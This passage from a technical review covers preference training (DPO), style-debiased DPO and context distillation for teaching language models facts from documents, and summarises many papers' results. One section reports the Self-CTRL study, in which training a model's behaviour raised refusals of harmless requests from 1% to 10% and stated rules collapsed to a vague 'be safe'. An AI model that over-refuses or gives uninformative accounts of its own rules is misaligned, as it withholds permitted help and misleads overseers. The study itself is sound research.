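The formula assumes that every answer has a nonzero probability both with and without the document, that each question has unlimited pairs, and that training finds the best possible solution. Language models meet the first condition in principle, since they give every text a nonzero probability. In practice, most answers never appear in a finite sample, so the sample can't determine their ratios.

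The shortage of pairs matters more, because Autonomous Learning draws only one pair per question, and in a single pair the chosen answer wins 100% of the time. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, and no finite gap minimizes it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* for a simplified model with a separate parameter for each answer, trained on pairs that have no answers in common. In that setting, every optimal solution drives the probability of the rejected answers to zero for any value of β, though a larger β slows the approach.

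A real network uses the same weights for every question, so pairs about related questions partly make up for the missing repeats. The formula is therefore still a fair guide to the direction of training, but how far the model moves in that direction on any single question depends mostly on when training stops.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it can keep the model closer to the reference. At the start of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is exactly −β/2, so a very small β permits a very large move but provides very little gradient to produce it. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on general preference data with plain gradient descent, keeping the learning rate the same throughout. The model moved farthest from the reference at a β of 0.002, where the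 KL divergence reached 0.83 per token. At 0.01 it reached 0.54, and at the smallest setting, 0.0005, the model stayed close to the reference. AdamW, the more usual optimizer, rescales its steps and hides much of this effect until β is even smaller.

The loss value is not a reliable measure of how far a model has moved from the reference model, because the loss depends on β times the gap. Kruzhilov shows runs with nearly identical loss curves whose distances from the reference model differ several-fold.

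### Both answers can lose probability

If the data cover every answer, they fix the gap between every two answers, and because probabilities sum to one, this determines the whole distribution. A single pair fixes only one gap. Suppose the probabilities again start at 0.20 for the correct answer, 0.70 for the error and 0.10 for a third answer, with the correct answer as chosen and the error as rejected. Training could change them to 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05, or to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. The DPO loss is the same in both cases because the correct answer is about three times as likely as the error. But in the second case, the correct answer is less likely than it was before training, and the third answer is now the most likely.

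Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, explain why training tends to lower the rejected answer's probability rather than raise the chosen answer's. A short answer with a probability of 0.20 can become at most five times more likely, but its probability can fall by any factor. The loss's derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability also grows as that probability shrinks. Driving that probability towards zero is enough to minimize the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen answer.

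In the original problem, the penalty for drifting from the reference model prevents this because it covers all possible answers. DPO evaluates the penalty only on answers in the data. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the problem that penalizes drift only on those answers. If any answer outside the data has a reward at least as high, every ideal solution to that version cuts the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer to at most 37% of their original values. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) also attributes this drop in probability to an oversimplified penalty and restores the full one. The method has to approximate the full penalty because computing it exactly would mean going through every possible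 answer.

A theorem from Pan and colleagues seems to contradict this, stating that an answer missing from the data keeps its probability during DPO training. But the proof assumes that training updates each answer's score separately, which ignores that probabilities must sum to one and that different answers share model weights.

Measurements don't support the theorem either. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a standard set of human preferences. The rejected answers lost 26.35 units of log-probability. The chosen answers lost 11.90, which made them about 150,000 times less likely, while the outputs that the model already favoured gained 5.85. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports training GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs, far longer than is usual in practice. The average log-probability of the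 chosen answers fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap between them therefore widened by 116.9, which is a large improvement by DPO's own measure.

The probability of the chosen answer falls mainly because it is so similar to the rejected one. If each answer had its own parameters, a training step would always make the chosen one more likely. In a network, they share parameters, so lowering the probability of one text also lowers that of similar texts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the example of training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", which can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". Context-supplied and closed-book answers to the same question often share most of their words, so they may well have the same problem. Mouiche and Bahi also found that when training makes an unlikely answer even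 less likely, the lost probability tends to go to whatever was already most likely. In closed-book training, that may be the confident error, whose probability could then rise even though it wasn't in the training pair.

Won and colleagues argue that a fall in the probability of the chosen answers isn't always a defect. A model learning to follow varied instructions may need to spread its probability over more answers, which leaves less for the ones it already favoured, including the chosen answers. For factual questions, they expect the model to do better by concentrating its probability on fewer answers, and their experiment supports this. They trained Mistral-7B on instruction data with ordinary DPO and with a variant that raises the probability of the chosen answers. The variant did better on eight question-answering benchmarks and mostly worse on general instruction-following. Training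 a model to recall a document is much closer to question answering.

The length of training also matters. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, with β at 0.01. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. GPT-4 chose the trained model's summaries over the untrained model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Such a decline isn't inevitable, since Autonomous Learning used the same β for three epochs and its exam scores still rose, but it is a good reason to test the model after every epoch.

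The simplest of several fixes adds an ordinary fine-tuning term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability. Cho and colleagues object that at common settings this term outweighs DPO's own push on the chosen answer at least tenfold, so the result is mostly fine-tuning. They propose a bounded loss, which limits how much lowering the rejected answer's probability can reduce the loss. With a single pair, the optimum gives the chosen answer a probability of 1. Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push on a rejected answer once it is already unlikely. In their Pythia experiment, the chosen answers then gained 1.2 to 1.3 units instead of losing 11.90.

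In closed-book training, these repairs can reinforce errors, a risk their inventors had no reason to consider. A repaired loss raises the probability of the chosen answer more reliably, even if that answer came from a misread document. Ordinary DPO might have lowered that probability along with the rejected answer's. Checking the chosen answers is therefore more important with a repaired loss.

### Which answer may change

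So far the context-supplied answers have stayed fixed. A reward for agreement that let both answers change would behave very differently.

Suppose the document helps moderately, so that the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and the error 0.35 with the document, but 0.20 and 0.70 from memory. Two sampled answers, one with the document and one without, agree 37% of the time. If training can adjust both distributions freely to raise that rate, the first small step improves the odds of the correct answer from memory but worsens the odds with the document more than three times as fast. The distribution from memory is more concentrated on one answer, so the fastest way to increase agreement is to shift the distribution with the document toward it. If training continues, the model ends up producing the error for both prompts. From the same start, DPO with the context-supplied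 answers fixed and β at 0.5 would instead raise the probability of the correct answer from memory to 0.90.

With the more helpful document from the table, the context-supplied answer is more confident than the closed-book one, and two-way training ends at the correct answer. Two-way training tends to favour the more confident answer, whether it is closed-book or context-supplied, while one-way training favours whichever of the two someone decided to trust.

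In some applications it makes sense to let either side change. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) apply consistency training to a model's reports about itself. They ask the model in one prompt to describe how it handles a certain kind of request, and give it such a request in another. A reward measures how well the stated rule fits the response. They can train the rule to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the rule, or both at once. No document settles which side is right, so a developer should change the rule to get an honest description, or the behaviour to get a safer model.

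With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results depended heavily on whether training changed the model's behaviour, its stated rule, or both. Before training, 15% of attacks from the HarmBench safety test got a harmful response. Changing only the behaviour cut this to 0.5%, and changing both cut it to 3.5%. Another test measured how much the stated rule helped a second model predict refusals, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no help. The untrained model scored −0.09, so its rules were slightly misleading. Changing only the rule raised the score to 0.81 and changing both raised it to 0.66, but changing only the behaviour lowered it to −0.29. Behaviour training also increased refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

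A second experiment is closer to the case of the document, because one of the two kinds of output being matched had evidence behind it. Pres and colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. For half of the coins, the model saw example flips but never the probability. It learned to produce suitable flips for these coins but stated their probabilities poorly. On 40 of them, its statements had an R² of −0.40 against the true values, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always giving the average. The researchers then kept the flips fixed and trained the statements to match them, which raised R² to 0.60. On ten coins left out of this stage, R² reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90. Training for agreement made the statements more accurate because the flips already reflected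 the true probabilities.

Without such an anchor, Pres and colleagues ran into the degenerate fixed points they had warned of in their position paper. The stated rules often shrank to "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and so doesn't help predict what the model will do. To prevent this, and to stop the model from refusing everything, they added ordinary instruction training, prompts that force the rules to be specific, and a second reward that penalizes needless refusals.

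Even when they meant to change only the rule or only the behaviour, they added a penalty to limit drift in the other, because both come from the same weights. The DPO loss on closed-book pairs has no such penalty for the prompt with the document, so training may change how a model reads the document as well as what it remembers. If the model wrote all the pairs in advance, the targets at least stay fixed. But if it rewrites them during training, as in some of the Autonomous Learning runs, an error it has just learned to give from memory can appear in its answers with the document and become the next target.

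## When the rejected answer from memory was already right

The calculations so far treated an answer as a single fact, but DPO compares whole texts, and two texts can state the same fact in different words. When a model already knows part of the material, many of its closed-book answers are right. These answers, like the rejected one about otters and shellfish, differ from the chosen answers mainly in length and phrasing. DPO still makes the rejected text less likely, including any true statements in it.

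Yamamoto and Kawahara measured how often the rejected answer was already right, and in September 2026 proposed a repair called style-debiased DPO. They tested on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. In the first stage of training, they continued the pre-training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text explaining how the people, places and things in 265 articles relate to each other. This raised its closed-book accuracy from 41.24% to 56.21%. For the second stage, GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote questions with worked answers from the same material. The worked answers became the chosen answers, and the Llama model's own closed-book answers became the rejected ones.

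The chosen answer here is a reference answer that another model built from the source text, not the context-supplied answer of the model in training. The experiments show what happens when the rejected answer in a closed-book pair is right, but they provide less evidence about the chosen answer.

One question is about how Charlie, the last man on Earth, responds to the Chrysler Building. The chosen answer (76 words) and the rejected answer (116 words) both give option C, that the building's grandeur is hollow without living people. GPT-5 mini judged roughly two thirds of the rejected answers correct, including this one.

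### How style gets into the training signal

At the start of training, every pair pulls equally hard, and the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The facts differ from one question to the next, but the style difference is much the same in every pair, so its effect accumulates over training. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that, for a simplified model, DPO learns any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected answers, starting with the first update. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the average difference stays the same. In one experiment, a language model learned to compare hotels from preferences that depended on price, distance and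 rating. Irrelevant traits such as lobby size were correlated with the better hotels in the training data. The model picked the better hotel 92% of the time when that correlation held and 64% when it was reversed.

Closed-book pairs are highly vulnerable to this because one source writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. On QuALITY, the rejected answer was longer than the chosen one in at least 98% of pairs, and on average 2.2 to 3.5 times as long, depending on the question format.

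Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence in *Mask-DPO* that DPO loses accuracy by penalizing true content. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had a second model mark each sentence as true or false. The answer with the highest share of true sentences became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. Ordinary DPO on these pairs raised the share of true sentences in answers to new questions from 49.2% to 68.4%. When the loss ignored true sentences in rejected answers and false ones in chosen answers, the share reached 77.5%.

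Gu, Zhang and colleagues also tried something much closer to closed-book training, in which the model wrote the chosen answers with a reference document in the prompt and the rejected answers without it. The share of true sentences fell to 39.4%, well below the untrained model's. On the same test questions, the trained model produced 877 true sentences and 1,347 false ones, compared with 461 and 476 before training. The model seems to have learned to write answers as long as those it wrote with the document, and to have filled the extra length with guesses, though other explanations are possible. This is a bad result for this way of training, and it occurred even with a method designed to protect true sentences.

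### Reversing the pairs that differ only in style

Style-debiased DPO begins by having a judge model, again GPT-5 mini, score each rejected answer from 0 to 1 for factual agreement. A score below 0.5 counts as wrong. Let *c* be 1 for a pair whose rejected answer is wrong and 0 for a pair that differs only in style, and let *p* be the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. Writing *m* for Δ(*y_w*) − Δ(*y_l*), the gap that ordinary DPO widens, the loss is

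$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SD}} = c\,\big[-\log\sigma(\beta m)\big] + (1-c)\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[-\log\sigma(-\beta m)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second has a minus sign inside σ, which swaps the preferred and rejected labels, so training favours the model's own correct answer over the reference answer.

Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate the weight *p*/(1−*p*) with five pairs. In two of them the rejected answer is wrong, and in the other three it differs from the chosen answer only in style. Suppose each pair pushes the model one unit towards the style of the chosen answers, and the first two also push it one unit towards the facts. Ordinary DPO adds these pushes up and moves the model five units towards that style and two towards the facts. With the new loss, *p* is 2/5, so the weight is 2/3, and each style-only pair pushes backwards by 2/3. Together they cancel the two units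 of style from the other pairs, so the model moves only towards the facts, by two units.

This cancellation is exact only on average and at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in both groups of pairs. Length, at least, roughly meets that last condition. On QuALITY's multiple-choice questions, the wrong rejected answers averaged 146 words and the correct ones 134.

Reversing most of the pairs lowers the probability of the reference answers in them, including the token that ends each answer. In early runs, the model did not end its answers and repeated one sentence up to the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore left the end token out of the loss. They also added a penalty that stops correct closed-book answers from becoming less likely than they were before this stage, and mixed in about as many general preference pairs as new ones.

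The reversal also trains the model on graded samples of its own answers, an effect they don't discuss. They give wrong answers a weight of 1 − *p* and correct ones a weight of *p*, which keeps the same ratio. Apart from a small adjustment for the judge's confidence, the first update therefore uses these weights to lower the probability of each wrong closed-book answer and raise that of each correct one. Basic reinforcement learning would use exactly the same weights if it gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and measured each reward against the average. The improvement could come from this grading as much as from the cancelled style, and the published comparisons can't separate the two.

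A run with random labels on the style-only pairs would help to separate them, but Yamamoto and Kawahara say they have not done one. Moya and colleagues use random labels in their remedy, tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features. In the hotel experiment, tie training raised accuracy under the reversed pattern from 64% to 87%. Randomly labelled ties have no average effect until the model starts to favour one style, so they shrink the bias without removing it. Reversed labels can remove it from the start, but they introduce a new bias if the style difference varies between the two groups.

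Ties also differ in how much they help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model learns nothing from a tie if training has left it indifferent between the two answers. The paper's less computationally demanding selection rule keeps the ties where DPO has created the strongest preference, and only requires calculating the answers' probabilities. Closed-book training produces thousands of ties, so a rule like this could save a lot of computation.

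### Results on QuALITY, and why filtering fell short

Yamamoto and Kawahara tested several losses on the same 52,582 pairs. The table gives closed-book accuracy in percent on QuALITY's four-option questions, at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Second stage | Best | End |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.21 | – |
| DPO, original settings | 52.77 | 47.01 |
| DPO, best learning rate | 56.53 | 56.27 |
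| DPO, correct rejected answers filtered out | 56.79 | 56.56 |
| SamPO | 57.32 | 57.32 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17 | 57.98 |

At its original settings, DPO made the model worse, partly because it damaged formatting. By the end of the run, only 64% of responses contained an answer in the required form. A lower learning rate prevented this damage but barely raised the score. SamPO, a variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, gained 1.1 points, so answer length was part of the problem but probably not all of it.

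Yamamoto and Kawahara tried discarding every pair whose rejected answer is correct. They tested both ways of judging correctness at three learning rates, and the best result, shown in the table, was only 0.58 points above the starting model. Filtering removes the pairs that teach only style, but the remaining pairs still match a chosen reference answer with a longer rejected answer from the model, so they all push style in the same direction, with nothing to counteract them. Filtering also discards the correct answers that the new loss reinforces.

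One of the paper's ablations overstates the case for reversal. The score fell from 59.17% to 55.82% without reversal, but the run without it also used twice the learning rate. At that higher rate, the full method peaked at only 56.61%. A fairer comparison is between the 59.17% run and filtered DPO with the same learning rate and judging method, which reached 56.13%, still three points lower.

The gain also varies between runs. Over three seeds, the best checkpoints averaged 58.55%, with a standard deviation of 1.75. The weakest of them, at 56.57%, barely beat the starting model. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 56.83%, and one run scored below the starting model.

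Long training causes repetition too. At the best checkpoint, 2.8% of responses ran to the length limit, but by the end of training 14% did, usually because the model stated its answer early and then repeated an explanatory sentence. When these responses contained a usable answer, it was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the other responses.

The share of rejected answers that were correct also depends on how the answers are judged. When GPT-5 mini saw only the two answers to QuALITY's multiple-choice questions, it counted about 89% of the rejected ones as correct. When it also saw the article, it counted about 67% as correct. But the second method scores key terms and nuance as well as facts, and it marks down answers that share little wording with the article, so some of the third that failed may be right but vague. Both methods counted most of the rejected answers as correct,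 though no person checked the scores.

### Facts that change over time

The second benchmark, AToKE, tests knowledge of facts that change over time. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. A model has to learn the later fact without losing the earlier one, and answer with whichever fits the question. Yamamoto and Kawahara taught three models 8,819 such changes by continued pre-training and then applied each loss.

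| Model | Wrong rejected answers | Before | DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

In 85.2% of Llama's pairs, the two answers differed only in style, and DPO undid much of what the model had just learned. Accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.620 on the newer facts and from 0.878 to 0.855 on the older ones. The new loss function raised both above 0.97. DPO harmed Qwen most, which had the largest share of correct rejected answers, and Gemma least, which had the smallest. We would expect this pattern if penalizing correct answers caused the damage, though it comes from only three models.

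Even a successful run can replace one fact with another. On questions that named a period and asked about newer facts, Qwen lost 1,001 correct answers during style-debiased training and gained 725. In 71.8% of the losses, it gave the answer to a different case in the dataset, attaching a true fact it had learned in training to the wrong person.

These results come from one random seed, and GPT-5 mini both labelled the training pairs and graded the test answers, so any systematic error it makes would affect both. It also accepted long answers if they contained the right fact and nothing that contradicted it. Llama's answers grew from an average of six words to 272, mostly through repetition, and one repeats the same sentence about the Hungarian national team 113 times. Length is less of a concern for Gemma's gain, because its answers stayed at about ten words.

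The model also lost some of its earlier abilities. In the Llama experiment on AToKE, its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.085, from 0.682 to 0.597. Continued pre-training caused 0.072 of that drop, and the second stage caused the other 0.013. The general preference pairs in the second stage probably helped keep the further loss small, but there was no run without them to show by how much.

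### When most rejected answers are wrong

Plain DPO can work well on self-generated pairs if the model doesn't yet know the material. An earlier paper, *PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026), trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 128 Japanese entertainment news stories from May to July 2024, after the model's original training data ended. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 200 paraphrases of each article and 50 questions with answers. The model trained on the paraphrases, then on the questions and answers, and finally with DPO, using the article-based answer as the chosen response and its answer from memory as the rejected one.

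In the first round, accuracy on 100 sampled training questions rose from 0.02 to 0.14 after the paraphrases, 0.38 after fine-tuning and 0.67 after DPO. The model wrote its rejected answers after fine-tuning, when its accuracy was 0.38, so about 62% of them were wrong. On newly written questions about the same articles, it scored 0.54 after this round and at most 0.68 over seven rounds. Without DPO, the best score in six rounds was 0.46. With 500 questions per article instead of 50, the full method reached 0.82 in its second round. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the effect of DPO is too large to explain by chance.

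The wrong answers in this experiment were often partly right. Asked which three songs by Fujii Kaze topped a chart in Thailand, the fine-tuned model named all three correctly but then invented a claim that one had stayed at number one for six weeks, so the judge marked the answer wrong. After DPO, the model named the songs and stopped. In this case, copying the style of the short reference answers also made the answer more accurate, so some of DPO's success may come from brevity. This could also explain why DPO did not help Gemma on AToKE, although 73% of its rejected answers were wrong. Those answers were already only about fourteen words long, so there was little to cut.

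*Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also covers a case where the rejected answer should be wrong. Its method replaces single facts, using the new fact as the chosen answer and the model's current answer as the rejected one, which is updated during training. The model generates each token of the rejected answer from the preceding tokens of the chosen answer, so the two should differ little in style.

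Other abilities declined more in *PASTA* than in the later work. On a Japanese conversation benchmark, the model's score fell from 4.42 to 4.11 after one round and to 3.81 after seven. Yamamoto and Kawahara call the degradation minimal, which seems to understate it.

### Storing a fact and producing it when asked

Yamamoto and Kawahara explain their later results by splitting accuracy into two factors:

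$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Pr(\text{stored})\times\Pr(\text{produced when asked}\mid\text{stored})$$

In their account, continued pre-training raises the first factor and preference training raises the second. They point out that most closed-book answers were already correct before the preference stage, and that DPO and the new loss used the same reference answers but only the new loss improved the model. Their account is plausible, but this evidence is not conclusive, because the reference answers restate facts from the test articles, and on AToKE the training questions cover the same facts as the test. The new loss might simply be better at getting the model to store those facts.

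Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, offer cleaner evidence for the second factor. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions directly, rewarding correct answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, and removed every test question about a fact in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. The training had not supplied the tested facts, so the model must have had them already. After training, its first or second answer was often as good as the best of 16 or 32 tries before training, and with 256 tries the untrained model nearly matched the trained one. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) likewise finds that training on rare facts lets the model produce common ones that it could not produce before.

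DPO on fixed pairs reached only 30.5% in the same test. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from fresh samples, both right and wrong. Style-debiased DPO also uses fixed pairs, but its reversed labels at least let the model learn from its correct answers.

Even much stronger models have a lot of stored knowledge that they fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it given the article's preceding text, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning first. *Inside-Out* (2025) examined three models' internal states and found on average 40% more knowledge there than in their answers.

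However, preference training can't help a model recall a fact it hasn't stored. When Yamamoto and Kawahara skipped the paraphrase stage in *PASTA*, accuracy on new questions never passed 0.32, even with DPO. Once the facts are stored, training the model to recall them can take much less data than storing more. Yamamoto and Kawahara estimate that matching the QuALITY gain by continued pre-training alone would take another 409 million tokens, about forty times the preference data they used. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single point on another paper's scaling curve.

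Part of that gain may come from longer answers. Before the preference stage, the model mostly ignored the instruction to reason first, and its responses averaged 28 words. After style-debiased DPO, they averaged 200, and the model usually retold part of the story before choosing an option. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that writing down related facts helps a model recall the one it needs. They also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of hard factual questions from 20.6% to 26.2% by replacing its reasoning with the repeated filler phrase "Let me think". Measuring how much of the QuALITY gain comes from longer answers would require making the earlier model reason at the same length.

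Gekhman and colleagues also found that when a model invents facts in its reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. The QuALITY model had the same weakness. It reliably answered 443 questions that both the earlier model and the model trained with ordinary DPO got wrong, but it failed on 303 that both got right. When it was wrong, it typically gave a coherent but false account of the story, as confidently as when it was right.

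## Matching the whole answer distribution instead of contrasting two answers

In context distillation, the teacher is the model with the document in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the document. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, so it needs no rejected answer, unlike training on preference pairs. Where the document makes no difference to the next token, the two already agree and the student gets no training signal.

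The usual reference for the method is *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022), which covers task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. A year earlier, Askell and colleagues had distilled a prompt of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. One of the 2022 experiments bears on replacing old knowledge, though neither group set out to teach a model facts from documents. Snell, Klein and Zhong trained a student to link id numbers with task instructions, then distilled it again to change the links. When each id always came with inputs from its own task, the score for the correct links rose from 49 to 68, but the score for the wrong ones also rose, from 48 to 61. The student could recognize a task by its inputs and ignore the id. Mixing inputs from all the tasks under every id brought the correct score to 70 and cut the wrong one to 16.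 Removing the old links therefore required well-chosen training inputs as well as good targets.

### The loss and its ideal solution

For a question *x*, a document *c* and an answer *y*, a common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

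Here π₀ is the teacher, π_θ is the student, |*y*| is the length of the answer in tokens, and *y*_{<t} is the part of the answer before token *t*. The sum in the KL divergence runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Both models score the same answer text, and their prompts differ only in whether they include the document.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, as in the first stage of Autonomous Learning, uses only the tokens that the teacher produced. If the teacher is evenly split between "rock" and "stone", each training answer pushes the student towards one and away from the other, and these pushes average out only over many samples. Distillation gives the student both probabilities at once. With unlimited samples from the teacher's own distribution, the two methods would have the same ideal solution. But people often sample the training answers at a low temperature, which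 makes likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of 0.25, a 60–40 split becomes 84–16, so fine-tuning trains the student towards a more confident distribution than the teacher's.

The ideal student copies the teacher's answer distribution. DPO would give the same result with β at 1, but at the usual smaller values it overshoots that distribution. When the teacher has misread the document, copying is safer than overshooting because the student becomes no more confident in the error than the teacher was, though it still learns the error.

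### Prompt distillation against fine-tuning and retrieval

*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to plain documents and calls it prompt distillation. The model writes questions about a document and answers them with the document in its prompt. A frozen copy of the model, also given the document, computes the next-token probabilities at each position in those answers, and the student learns to match them without the document. Training changes only an added set of weights, a LoRA adapter.

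They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1.5, high enough to produce some errors. These errors do little harm because the answer text is only an input to both models. The training target is the teacher's distribution at each point, which can still give a bad token a low probability. Sampling at 0.25 lowered the average score by 1.1 points. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, scored 2.4 points lower with the noisier answers.

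The main test used Squadshifts, which has four sets of questions, one each about Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Each set had 1,000 test questions about roughly 200 documents, and the model wrote 30 training questions for every test question, or about 150 per document. HotpotQA tested whether the student could combine facts from two paragraphs after training on questions about one paragraph at a time. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, tested abilities the student had before this training. The table gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct's percentage of correct answers, averaged separately over the four Squadshifts sets and over six MMLU-Pro subjects.

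| Method | Squadshifts | HotpotQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from memory | 35.6 | 53.0 | 38.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.7 | 63.3 | 31.9 |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4 | 70.0 | 34.0 |
| Prompt distillation with a drift penalty | 87.8 | – | 37.2 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | 89.2 | 79.5 | – |
| Prompt distillation, with retrieval | 90.0 | 81.7 | – |
| Untrained, with the right document | 93.9 | – | – |

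On Squadshifts, the prompt-distilled model answering from memory nearly matches retrieval, though retrieval there often finds the wrong document. On HotpotQA, retrieval leads by 9.5 points. Increasing the number of training questions from 30 to 100 per paragraph raised prompt distillation's score to 73.7% and fine-tuning's to 68.9%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also graded the answers, and a manual check found about 2% of its grades clearly wrong, too few to explain gaps this large.

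Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning shrinks as the training data grow. On the *New York Times* set, distillation scored 83.0% and fine-tuning 72.4% with five training questions per test question. With 200, the scores were 96.8% and 93.3%. This is roughly the expected pattern if fine-tuning does worse mainly because it trains on noisier versions of the same targets.

A stronger teacher did not help. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers and supplied the probabilities, the 8B model averaged 87.8% on Squadshifts, slightly below the 88.4% it reached with its own answers and probabilities. Kujanpää and colleagues suggest that the student's training goes partly toward imitating the larger model's style. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which wrote poor training answers and improved when a 14B model wrote them instead.

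### The direction of the divergence and the source of the text

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. The loss above uses forward divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability and so penalizes the student for giving little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse divergence weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. A student able to match the teacher exactly would learn the same distribution with either loss. One that can't will tend to cover all of the teacher's likely answers under forward divergence and concentrate on a few of them under reverse divergence.

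The direction of the divergence also affects how training on new facts starts. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the student gives it 0.001, and both put the rest on the same wrong token. Forward divergence then pushes the correct token's score up about a hundred times as hard as reverse divergence does, because the reverse gradient has the student's probability of 0.001 as a factor.

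Kujanpää and colleagues also found that forward divergence scored higher than reverse. With a distillation temperature of 2, which flattens both distributions before they are compared, forward divergence averaged 88.4% on Squadshifts and reverse averaged 86.4%. Without the flattening, the scores were 86.8% and 81.3%. The flattening would raise the student's probability of 0.001 to about 0.03, which probably explains why it helps the reverse version more.

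The answer text can be written in advance with the document in view, or the student can write it during training. Text written in advance never shows the student how to continue after its own mistakes. In on-policy training, the student writes an answer without the document, and the teacher then scores it token by token. In the Super Bowl example, the model correctly answered gold from memory and then gave a false date. DPO would reject that whole answer. A teacher with a passage that gave the date could leave "gold" alone and shift probability from 2011 to 2016 at the point where the student went wrong. The text after the false date is harder to correct, since the teacher must then continue a sentence that already contains an error.

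Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, compared forward divergence on fixed text with reverse divergence on the student's own text. Their contexts were optimized system prompts and a model's notes on its past attempts at a task. On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 59.4% untrained, 66.4% with the system prompt, 71.0% after distillation on fixed text and 76.3% after on-policy distillation. On classifying harmful posts, the two kinds of distillation tied at about 83%. The comparison changes both the direction of the divergence and the text, so it can't separate their effects. Reverse divergence may also suit instructions better than facts, since a model can usually already produce the instructed behaviour.

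Both trained students in the medical test beat the model that still had the system prompt, so they did more than copy its answers. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) explored the source of such gains by giving the teacher contexts that lacked the correct solution, such as shuffled solutions or general worked examples. On-policy distillation still substantially improved Qwen3's scores on three competition mathematics sets, in some cases by more than when the teacher had the correct solutions. A higher score after distillation is therefore weak evidence that the student learned what the context contained, unless the test requires knowledge the student could only have gained from that context.

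### Self-distillation fine-tuning on new facts

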